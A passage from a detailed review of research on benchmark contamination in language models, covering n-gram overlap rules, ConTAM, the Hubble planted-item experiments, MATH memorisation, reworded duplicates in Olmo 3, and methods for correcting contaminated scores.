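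| ARC-Easy | C4 | 99.98% | 11.65 | 60.8% |
| HellaSwag | FineWeb-Edu | 99.95% | 11.21 | 46.6% |
| HellaSwag | DCLM | 99.96% | 11.06 | 48.5% |
| HellaSwag | C4 | 99.95% | 11.04 | 49.0% |

### Why coverage stops being informative

All three corpora contain practically every word of ARC-Easy, yet the models trained on them differ by up to 13 points in score. C4 contains only 15 fewer of the benchmark's roughly 179,000 words than FineWeb-Edu, far too few to explain the gap on a test with thousands of questions. DCLM contains the most words, but the model trained on it has the second-highest score.

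The paper describes these percentages as shares of the benchmark's vocabulary, but they must be shares of its running words, because the count for HellaSwag is 8.3 million, many times the number of distinct words in English. They therefore correspond to mention coverage, which is higher than coverage of distinct words. For the ten benchmarks together, a 5% sample of DCLM contains 95.8% of the distinct words and a 5% sample of FineWeb-Edu contains 94.1%, although each contains more than 99.9% of the running words. The missing words are so rare in the benchmarks that they contribute less than 0.14% of the UCE, and the researchers got the same ranking of the two corpora without them.

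Nearly every word in a test occurs at least once in billions of words of text, so the share of test words found in a corpus is almost the same for all large corpora, though the frequencies of those words still differ. The gap of 0.45 bits between FineWeb-Edu and C4 means that the words of ARC-Easy are on average about 1.37 times as common in FineWeb-Edu (2^0.45, a geometric average). Entity coverage on a test about famous people would also be almost the same for all large corpora, since each would mention nearly all of them.

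With the largest models, lower UCE went with a better score on all ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, C4 has both the lowest UCE and the highest score despite its weaker reputation, so UCE does not simply identify the better corpus. The agreement on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, means little because scores ranged from 23.8% to 25.2%, which is no better than guessing. Among the smallest models, SWAG, another test of continuations, is an exception. OpenWebText has a slightly lower UCE than C4 on it, but its model scored a point lower.

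Word frequency could affect these scores directly, because the models choose the option they assign the highest probability, and familiar words raise that probability. It could also indicate what a corpus is about. A corpus with many uses of "evaporation" probably contains more explanations of evaporation, and a model trained on it will learn more science. UCE cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not account for word order, and it mispredicts the results on BLiMP, a test of grammar, where DCLM has the lowest UCE but the DCLM model scored 61%, against about 81% for the other two.

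### Choosing documents by their words

Because the corpora differ in more than word frequency, the researchers also varied UCE within a single corpus. They calculated how much each document raised or lowered the UCE for seven of the benchmarks together, then selected subsets of between 20% and 80% of the documents, favouring those that lowered it. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each subset.

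On DCLM, keeping the best fifth of the documents lowered UCE by 0.27 bits and raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks from 58.9% to 62.5%. Across the selections, accuracy rose by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend, so the selected documents were not simply better in general. At 14 points per bit, the difference in UCE between FineWeb-Edu and C4 would account for about six points of their 13-point gap on ARC-Easy, though the rate is an average over seven benchmarks and could be higher for this one.

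Choosing documents whose words resemble the benchmark's helped in the experiment, but the words may not be the cause, because documents with similar words also tend to have similar subjects. BETR, a rival method, compares vectors to select documents whose overall content resembles the benchmark items. On DCLM it lowered UCE by only about a third as much, yet its model scored 63.0% on the seven benchmarks. The gain therefore doesn't require a large drop in UCE, and UCE is best treated as a convenient sign of similarity.

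### Removing 13-word matches

A corpus that contains the benchmark itself would also have a lower UCE and produce higher scores, so the researchers checked for shared phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. A 15-word sentence, for example, contains three 13-grams: words 1 to 13, 2 to 14 and 3 to 15. A 13-gram match means that the test item and the corpus share one such sequence. Matches of 13 words are rarely coincidental, unless the words come from a quotation, a legal notice or some other stock text.

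The researchers checked for overlap in two ways, using the models trained on DCLM. First, they removed from the test data the 161 of 36,934 scored questions that shared a 13-gram with the corpus. The advantage of training on the selected documents over a random selection changed only from 4.13 points to 4.16. Second, they removed from the corpus every document that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, which was 0.13% of DCLM's 630 million documents. They then made both selections again and trained new models. The advantage fell to 3.40 points, a decrease no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

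Copied passages therefore explain little or none of the gain from selecting documents. The researchers did not repeat the retraining for the gaps between corpora, so the matches are the only evidence there. On ARC-Easy, copying could change a score by a few tenths of a point at most, because they flagged just six of the scored questions in FineWeb-Edu and eight in DCLM. For SciQ, another science test, the paper leaves open whether copying contributed to the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher, and in samples of up to a million documents, FineWeb-Edu matched 4.9% of SciQ items and C4 only 0.25%.

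None of these checks would find a reworded copy of a question. A 13-word rule can also miss an exact copy of a short item. "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", from a test discussed below, has only 11 words and so contains no 13-gram.

### How the rule changes the share flagged

Developers have used very different rules to decide which test items overlap with their training data. According to Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, GPT-3's developers flagged an item if it shared a single sequence of 8 to 13 words with the training data, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each item. Google's PaLM team flagged an item only if at least 70% of its n-grams occurred in the training data, and Meta's Llama 2 team allowed up to four mismatched tokens within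 a match.

Small changes in the matching rule can greatly change the measured overlap. Singh and colleagues searched the pre-training corpus of Llama 1 for the items of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. They found some overlap in 33.8% of the items when a match had to be at least 10 tokens long, and in 67.9% when the minimum was 8 tokens. The 13-word search in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* matched at most 0.12% of PIQA items, though it covered other corpora and only samples of them.

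A rule also has to specify how much of an item must match. Suppose an item has 40 tokens, and two separate stretches of it, 10 and 8 tokens long, occur in different documents. Three ways of scoring its overlap give quite different results:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are in any match | 18 ÷ 40 | 0.45 |
| Share of 8-grams that match | 4 ÷ 33 | 0.12 |
| Share of tokens in the longest match | 10 ÷ 40 | 0.25 |

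At a threshold of 0.3, only the first method flags the item. Singh and colleagues designed the third method themselves, so that an item would not get a high score from several unrelated stock phrases, such as "to make every square inch of the", which can turn up in mathematics problems.

### Choosing a rule by its effect on scores

There is no agreed answer to how much overlap makes an item contaminated, so Singh and colleagues proposed judging a rule by whether the items it flags have higher scores. Their procedure, called ConTAM, starts from the estimated performance gain, which is the accuracy on the whole benchmark minus the accuracy on the clean subset. If a rule flags a share c of the items:

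gain = c × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on clean items)

Suppose a rule flags half of a benchmark, and the model answers 90% of the flagged items and 70% of the clean ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which is 10 points higher than its accuracy on the clean items, so the estimated gain is 10 points. ConTAM plots this gain against the share of items flagged for many thresholds. If loosening the threshold raises the gain, the newly flagged items scored higher than the remaining clean ones, and Singh and colleagues count them as properly flagged. If the gain falls, they count the new items as false alarms. They choose the threshold with the highest ratio of gain to standard error.

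Singh and colleagues applied this analysis to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from Pythia. The longest-match method found a statistically significant gain from contamination in 54 of the 91 benchmark-model pairs, and the other methods found one in 33 to 37. Short matches of 8 tokens worked best on nearly all benchmarks. Requiring a phrase to occur more than once in the corpus made the results worse, because it left out items with higher scores. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. They conclude that earlier reports underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too many items or flagged too many harmless ones.

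Benchmarks with a high share of flagged examples did not always show a large gain. Their methods flagged up to about half of two commonsense tests, COPA and SIQA, but no model showed a significant gain on either. Knowing only that half of a benchmark overlaps with the training data is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust the score.

ConTAM looks for rules under which flagged items score higher, which is a weakness because items can also score higher when they are easy. If short questions were easier, a rule that flagged every short question would show a gain without searching any corpus. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the method is suitable only when there is already good reason to think a rule detects contamination. Choosing the best of many thresholds also tends to exaggerate the gain, though dividing by the standard error limits this.

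The gains on HellaSwag and PIQA may be partly of this kind. For multiple-choice tests, Singh and colleagues added only the correct answer to the question before searching for matches. On these two benchmarks, the model picks the answer with the most probable wording. An item whose correct answer uses common phrases is therefore more likely to match the corpus and easier to get right, even if nobody ever published the question. Singh and colleagues suspect this too, and doubt that all the extra matches should count as contamination.

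### A test with four subsets

A stricter approach is to fix the thresholds in advance and require agreement between several subsets. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Llama developers' contamination test on a one-billion-parameter language model they had trained on 40 billion distinct tokens of instructions and responses. They calculated the share of each item's tokens in matching n-grams and used these shares to group the items into four overlapping subsets. For each subset they computed Z, the difference between its average score and the average for the whole benchmark, divided by the standard error for a subset of that size. They concluded that contamination had raised a score only if Z was above 2 or below −2 in all four subsets.

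The test showed an effect on one benchmark, DROP, which asks questions about passages and often requires counting or arithmetic. The average for the whole benchmark was 82.3.

| Subset | Tokens in 13-gram matches | Items | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
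| Dirty | 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

The effect was no longer significant when matches were 20 tokens long instead of 13, and a smaller version of the model showed no effect at either length.

The four significant results required amount to only two. The clean and not-clean subsets together make up the whole benchmark, so if one is below average the other must be above it, and anyone who knows the subset sizes can calculate one Z from the other. The same is true of the other pair.

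The estimated gain on DROP is 82.3 − 81.1, or 1.2 points. Even if all of it came from contamination, it would hardly change the model's standing, since the next-best model in the researchers' comparison scored 71.5. It is also unclear whether contamination caused the gain. Going by the table, the 672 items with between 20% and 80% of their tokens in matches scored about 78, lower than the clean items. If exposure helped in proportion to the amount copied, they should have scored between the clean and the dirty items. The group is small, so this could be chance, or perhaps only a nearly complete copy helps. But the dirty items may also just be easier. Some of the matches could also be with a passage rather than with a question and its answer. The model is given the passage during the test, so having seen it in training would help less.

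### Whether overlapping items are easier anyway

Clean and overlapping subsets contain different questions, so, as with seen and unseen names, one subset may be easier for reasons unrelated to the overlap. This can make exposure look more or less helpful than it is. For example, long questions contain more n-grams and so have more chances to match. If they are also harder, the comparison will hide some of the benefit of exposure.

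*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in the Winograd Schema Challenge, an early test of common sense. Each item is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy," the model has to decide whether "he" is the man or the son. Changing "heavy" to "weak" changes the answer from the son to the man.

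For each item, Emami and colleagues searched the training data of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, for sentences that contained the item's two key phrases, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", within ten words of each other. They then used a standard search-engine formula to score how closely each sentence resembled the item. On the original challenge and two later tests in the same style, both models scored 2 to 10 points higher on items with at least one such sentence. The researchers warn that this could reflect some statistical quirk that makes the overlapping items easier, rather than anything the models remembered.

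Comparing the two models could have helped to show whether exposure matters or the overlapping items are just easier. The researchers found related sentences for 252 of the 273 original items in RoBERTa's training data but for only 53 in BERT's. If exposure matters, RoBERTa's lead over BERT should be larger on the roughly 200 items that overlap only with RoBERTa's data. If those items are just easier, BERT should do better on them too. The published results do not include this comparison. Removing the matching documents and training again, as in the experiment with DCLM, takes more compute but gives a clearer answer, because the questions stay the same.

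### Exact copies that did not help

The Winograd study also illustrates that an exact copy may not help a model. Many of the original items occur word for word on web pages that discuss the challenge. A copy of the sentence about the man and his son does not tell the model who was heavy, whereas "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" does, because only Melissa can be "she". As Emami and colleagues looked at closer matches, the advantage on the original challenge at first remained, but for RoBERTa it became a deficit of 2.6 points in the closest group, which they attribute to the exact copies.

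The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 37 of the challenge's items fell outside RoBERTa's closest group, so a deficit of 2.6 points is about one question. BERT, with six items in that group, had an advantage of 28.9 points. The paper also reports that 26 of the 29 items in the closest group were exact copies, although its table lists 236 items in that group for RoBERTa and six for BERT. On another test, RoBERTa's advantage grew steadily as the matches became closer. The explanation covers only copies without the answer, and a model could learn the answer from a web page that includes it.

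Another early study, *PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), found little effect from overlap in summaries. The researchers pre-trained a model to generate important sentences that had been removed from documents, then fine-tuned it to summarise texts. To check whether the pre-training data contained the summaries in four test sets, they measured the share of each summary's two-word sequences that occur in a single pre-training document. Only XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, had much overlap with C4, at 15% to 20% of the test summaries. Dropping those items changed the scores by no more than 1%. The researchers also read the model's summaries for items whose two-word sequences all occurred in one document. These were very different from the human summaries, which suggested to them that "there was no clear memorization".

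This is good evidence that the model was not reproducing memorized summaries, especially since it had many chances to learn them. It trained on about 4.1 billion examples, so if each was one page, it went through C4's 350 million pages nearly 12 times. The small change in the overall score is weaker evidence, because the flagged items were a minority. If they make up 20% of the test, a 1% change in the overall score could reflect a 5% difference between flagged and clean items. If they make up 15%, the difference could be nearly 7%.

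The check also covered only C4. The version of PEGASUS that scored higher on XSum was trained on HugeNews, a collection of 1.5 billion articles from news and similar websites, which seems more likely than C4 to contain the BBC's stories. It scored 47.2 on single-word overlap with the human summaries, against 45.2 for the version trained on C4. Much of that lead may come from training on news writing in general, since HugeNews also helped on another news test, but without a search of HugeNews nobody can tell how much came from articles in the test.

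## Test items put into the training data on purpose

Comparing overlapping items with clean ones can mislead, because items that overlap with a corpus by accident may be easier anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which items to put into the training data.

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a model that had seen none of them would answer 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. If the training corpus contains 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones, the model will score 62% on the questions in the corpus and 38% on the rest, even if exposure has no effect. Suppose instead that a researcher tosses a coin for each question and adds the question to the training data if the coin lands heads. The added questions and the remaining ones will each include about 50 easy and 50 hard questions, so the model will score about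 50% on both groups unless exposure makes a difference.

Random assignment also balances qualities that nobody measured, such as how easy an answer is to guess, but only on average, so the groups have to be large. With 1,000 items in each group and about half the answers correct, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a standard error of about two percentage points.

*LeakScale* (2026) treats exposure to a test as an intervention whose effect researchers can measure. It points out that studies of finished models rarely have the counterfactual, the score the same model would have had without the exposure. Removing documents and retraining supplies this score, but Kandpal and colleagues had to remove about 30% of their corpus to get it. Planting test items in the training data changes the corpus much less.

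An experiment that starts from an already trained model can measure only the effect of additional exposure, because the model may already have been trained on the test items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes this limit in its own experiment, which added 200 SQuAD questions to the further training of a small Pythia model. The experiment also tested the model on 200 held-out questions from the same benchmark, because exposure to some items can change the score on others.

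### Hubble

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models in pairs. In each pair, the standard model was trained on DCLM web text, and the perturbed model was trained on the same text with test questions, biographies, book passages and other material inserted between documents. The models in the four main pairs have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

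For most tests, the researchers randomly assigned each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies in the training data. To keep these numbers accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted text and dropped short items that the corpus already contained word for word. Together, the copies make up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

PopQA is the most relevant of these tests because its questions are about entities. Each planted copy is a question followed by its answer. At test time the model has to write the answer itself, and only an exact match counts, ignoring capitalization. A question about an obscure politician was as likely to get 64 copies as one about a head of state. Even when a question has no planted copies, the web text may mention the same people and state the same facts in other words.

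In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such effects in the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of which had copies in the training data, and measured how far each score was from the standard model's score on the same items. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

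| Test | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| MMLU | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Only 30% of the items had copies, so an error of 24 points on PopQA means that accuracy on those items rose by about 80 points (24 ÷ 0.3). The standard model therefore answered at most about a fifth of them correctly. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 39 points, and one copy by no more than 8. Some of those 8 points may come from practice with the format, because perturbed models also did slightly better than standard ones on PopQA questions with no copies. The other tests are multiple-choice, so the standard model already got many items right, which left less room for accuracy to rise.

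The effect also depends on the amount of other training data, the size of the model and when the copies appear in training. The same copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion, and larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item. When Wei and colleagues planted the material only in the first quarter of training, the memorisation was gone by the end of training. Planting it only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout. A count of how often a corpus mentions an entity also does not show when in training those mentions appear.

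Perturbed models mostly did no better than standard ones on test items that had not been planted in the training data. The exceptions were the small gain on PopQA and some gains on HellaSwag. Little gain is to be expected on PopQA, because learning where one person was born does not help with another person's occupation.

Scores on unseen items fell on WinoGrande, a larger test made up of pairs of items like those in the Winograd Schema Challenge. The researchers planted only one item from each pair, and the perturbed models did worse on its partner than on other unseen items. A model that has memorised that the man couldn't lift his son because the son was heavy may well choose the son again when "heavy" becomes "weak". Accuracy could also fall as the number of copies rose when the researchers planted items as multiple-choice questions but tested the models with fill-in-the-blank versions.

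Random assignment failed for one test, ELLie, which is about sentences with words left out. Many of its items share a first sentence, and such items often received different numbers of copies, so an item with no copies could still have near-copies in the training data. The standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, while the perturbed models scored above 50% even on items with no copies. Looking only at the perturbed models would therefore have greatly underestimated the effect of exposure. A test with several questions about the same person could have a milder version of this problem.

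The researchers also planted reworded MMLU questions instead of exact copies, and the resulting models did no better than chance on the originals. This is only weak evidence that rewording makes exposure harmless. With the same amount of training, even the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so these models may have been unable to apply what they had learned to multiple-choice questions.

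### Copies of a whole mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted MATH, a test that requires much longer answers. It has 5,000 competition problems, with solutions of up to 1,949 tokens. They trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the entire test. All the models took the same test, so differences between them cannot be due to the difficulty of the items. However, because the researchers planted every original item, they could not directly measure the effect on held-out items.

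With ten or fewer copies of the test items in the training data, scores stayed near those of models trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The test has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If that total includes the copies, 100 copies make up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. These are large shares, so the threshold of 100 copies is weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens.

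Cross-entropy was more sensitive to contamination than accuracy was. The researchers fitted a curve to estimate the lowest cross-entropy an uncontaminated model could reach on the solutions, and nearly all the models trained with a single copy fell below it. They describe one copy as potentially more useful than infinite computing power, but they extrapolated the limit from five small models.

When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, however many copies the training data contained. They conclude that the models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics. That is probably right for these models, but the models trained without copies could not solve the problems either. A larger model with some mathematical ability might learn more from the same copies.

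Long answers are also harder to memorise because a model can go wrong at any token. If it produces the memorised token 99% of the time, it will reproduce 10 tokens without error about 90% of the time, but 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. This helps explain why one copy can raise a score on PopQA, where answers are short, while ten copies had little effect on MATH. The risk of an error depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

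Further training can dilute or overwrite the copies. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed while training on up to 16 times as much text. The extra text lowered cross-entropy on MATH for models with few copies and raised it for models with many. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set also helped models with fewer than ten copies and hurt those with more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered cross-entropy in 14 of 17 cases, so the models got better at the task while forgetting the copies. A drop in test score after such fine-tuning could therefore indicate earlier contamination.

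### Reworded items in Olmo 3

Exact copies are fairly easy to find and remove, but reworded ones are not. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for both in the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model:

1. They took a 1% sample of its pre-training data and all of its post-training data, which developers use after pre-training to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text.
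2. A language model turned every text and test item into a vector, and the researchers ranked the texts by their similarity to each item.
3. For each item and dataset, they took 100 texts from the most similar 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether learning to solve the problem in the text would be enough to solve the test item.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and an even smaller share of the MBPP duplicates. But the definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and a general-purpose function that does this counts as a duplicate. Such tasks are common in programming, so many of the matches probably arose independently of the test.

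To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers randomly split each test in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, each with a worked solution written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items in both halves and on a related test. The table shows accuracy on MuSR, the test with invented stories, and on MBPP. The related test for MuSR is TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, and the one for MBPP is HumanEval, another programming test.

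| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, held-out half | TrueDetective | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, held-out half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 66.0 | 28.3 | n/a | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded copies | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, no duplicates | n/a | 68.6 | 25.1 | n/a | 48.8 | 53.1 |

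On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on the related test, TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. The TrueDetective result is weak evidence for it, because Olmo 3 scored close to the 24% expected from guessing, and a model that cannot do a test at all may not show a modest improvement. The gain was broader on MBPP, where reworded copies also raised the score on HumanEval by about 12 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies raised accuracy on the held-out half by 6.5 points, while reworded copies made little difference or lowered it. Olmo 3's training data already included exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic.

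The similar texts control for the possibility that any material on the same subject would help. They are a poor control for MuSR because the corpus contained little like it. The closest match had a similarity of only about 0.4 out of 1, and the researchers found no problems of the same type. A better control would be new stories written in the same style without reference to the test, with solutions by Claude. For the held-out half, copies of the other half come close to this. The equal gains on the two halves suggest that the model learned how to solve this type of problem from Claude's solutions, and that knowing particular answers added little.

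The researchers also tried a lower dose, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four rewordings of each of 125 seen MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out items than versions tuned without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the version without duplicates fell late in training, from 57.4% to 51.0%.

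They describe the dose as natural, but they estimated it from MBPP, and their search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR problems were as common in training data as simple programming tasks.

### Why held-out items gained here but not in Hubble

Several design differences could explain why the results differ. Hubble's planted questions came with only final answers, while the Olmo 3 experiments used worked solutions, from which a model could learn a method. Hubble's copies were also spread through pre-training, where they made up less than a thousandth of the text. In the Olmo 3 experiments, duplicates made up at least 5% of the fine-tuning data and came at the end of training, when exposure seems to have the most effect.

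The tests also differ in structure. MuSR's stories have a common structure, so practice on some can help with others. PopQA's questions are mostly separate facts, and worked examples would not teach a model where an unrelated person was born. This is probably enough to explain why PopQA's held-out items gained so little. Worked solutions late in training might have produced a different result on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a standard Hubble model on solutions to half of each test.

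### Correcting a score with planted items

Developers could also use planted items to correct a contaminated score. In what Wei and colleagues call spiking, developers add some test items to the training data at random and keep a record of them. They can then use these items to see how the model responds to text it has memorised.

The correction uses two estimates for each test item i. The first, pᵢ, is the probability that the item was in the training data. To obtain it, the researchers measure how predictable the model finds the item's text, then use the spiked items to convert that measure into a probability. The second, qᵢ, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. They estimate it from how confidently another language model gives the right answer. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered the item correctly and 0 if it did not, and let n be the number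 of items. The researchers compare the uncorrected score with three corrections:

weighted score = Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ ÷ Σ (1 − pᵢ)

imputed score = Σ qᵢ ÷ n

combined score = Σ [pᵢ qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ] ÷ n

The weighted score gives suspicious items less influence. The imputed score does not use the model's actual answers. The combined score uses the model's answers to items that look clean and replaces the others with estimates.

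Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 items correctly. It gets all 40 of the items that look suspicious (p = 0.9) right, and 30 of the other 60 (p = 0.1). The weighted score is (40 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.9) ÷ (40 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.9) = 31 ÷ 58, or about 53%. The combined score is about 45% if the suspicious items are hard (q = 0.3) and the others have q = 0.5. If all the items have q = 0.5, it is 52%, close to the weighted score.

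The weighted score therefore assumes that contaminated and clean items are equally difficult. The combined score can allow for a difference in difficulty, but only if q is accurate. Both scores also need accurate values of p and some clean items in the test.

The researchers tested the corrections on the Hubble models, where the standard model provides the correct value for comparison. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, when 30% of the test items had copies in the training data.

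| Correction | PopQA, 16 copies | PopQA, 64 or 256 | MMLU, 16 copies | MMLU, 64 or 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 24.0 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Weighted | 8.9 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Imputed | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Combined | 5.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The combined score works best on MMLU but leaves a large error on PopQA. The method separates heavily copied PopQA items from clean ones well, ranking the copied item as more suspicious in 99.5% of pairs, so the error must arise because p is too low for the copied items. An error of 18.2 points implies that they kept about two-thirds of the weight of clean ones. One likely reason is that many of the spiked items had only one copy. These items look almost the same as clean ones and pull the estimates towards the middle.

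The imputed score does very well on PopQA, but estimating q takes several hundred clean items with known results. A developer who has that many could test the model on them instead. Estimating p can take as few as ten spiked items, and Wikipedia passages often work just as well as items from the test.

Corrections can also make a score less accurate. When the contaminated MMLU items were easy, the uncorrected score was off by only 0.5 points, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. Weighting discounted those correct answers and raised the error to 7.5 points. Accidental contamination may often involve easy items, since questions about well-known subjects are usually easier and more likely to be on the web.

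The tests used only exact copies. A reworded item might not look unusually predictable, in which case the method would treat it as clean.

### What planted items imply for entity coverage

Planting a PopQA question in the training data adds mentions of its subject and answer, the fact that connects them, and the wording of the test question. Hubble measures the combined effect. Entity coverage probably hardly changed, because the web text is likely to mention most PopQA entities anyway, but accuracy on the planted questions rose by up to 80 points.

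Copies of a question also seem to raise accuracy far more than ordinary documents that mention the same entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in relevant documents went with a gain of about ten points, whereas in Hubble, 16 planted copies raised accuracy on PopQA by about 39 points. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to use Hubble's figures to estimate the effect of ordinary mentions.

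Hubble's biographies, which give invented people details such as a birthplace, a university and an occupation, are closer to ordinary text about an entity. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always pick out a missing detail if given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if given only the name. A model can therefore fail to recall facts about a person from the name alone, even when its training data repeats those facts.

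When the number of biographies per person was high, the model of this size recalled details more accurately when given the name if it had been trained on differently worded biographies rather than identical ones. An entity count is the same for 64 identical mentions as for 64 varied ones, although a model may learn more from the varied ones.

None of these experiments planted a name without information about the person or thing it belongs to. To test the effect of coverage alone, researchers could invent several thousand names and randomly assign each one to be left out of the corpus, appear only in uninformative lists, or appear in sentences that state facts. They would then use all the names in the same test passages and questions. The difference in accuracy between the listed names and the absent ones would be the effect of the name's presence. This effect should be close to zero for factual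 questions, because the lists contain no answers. It could be larger for named entity recognition, where a list of surnames may be enough to teach a model that a word is a surname.
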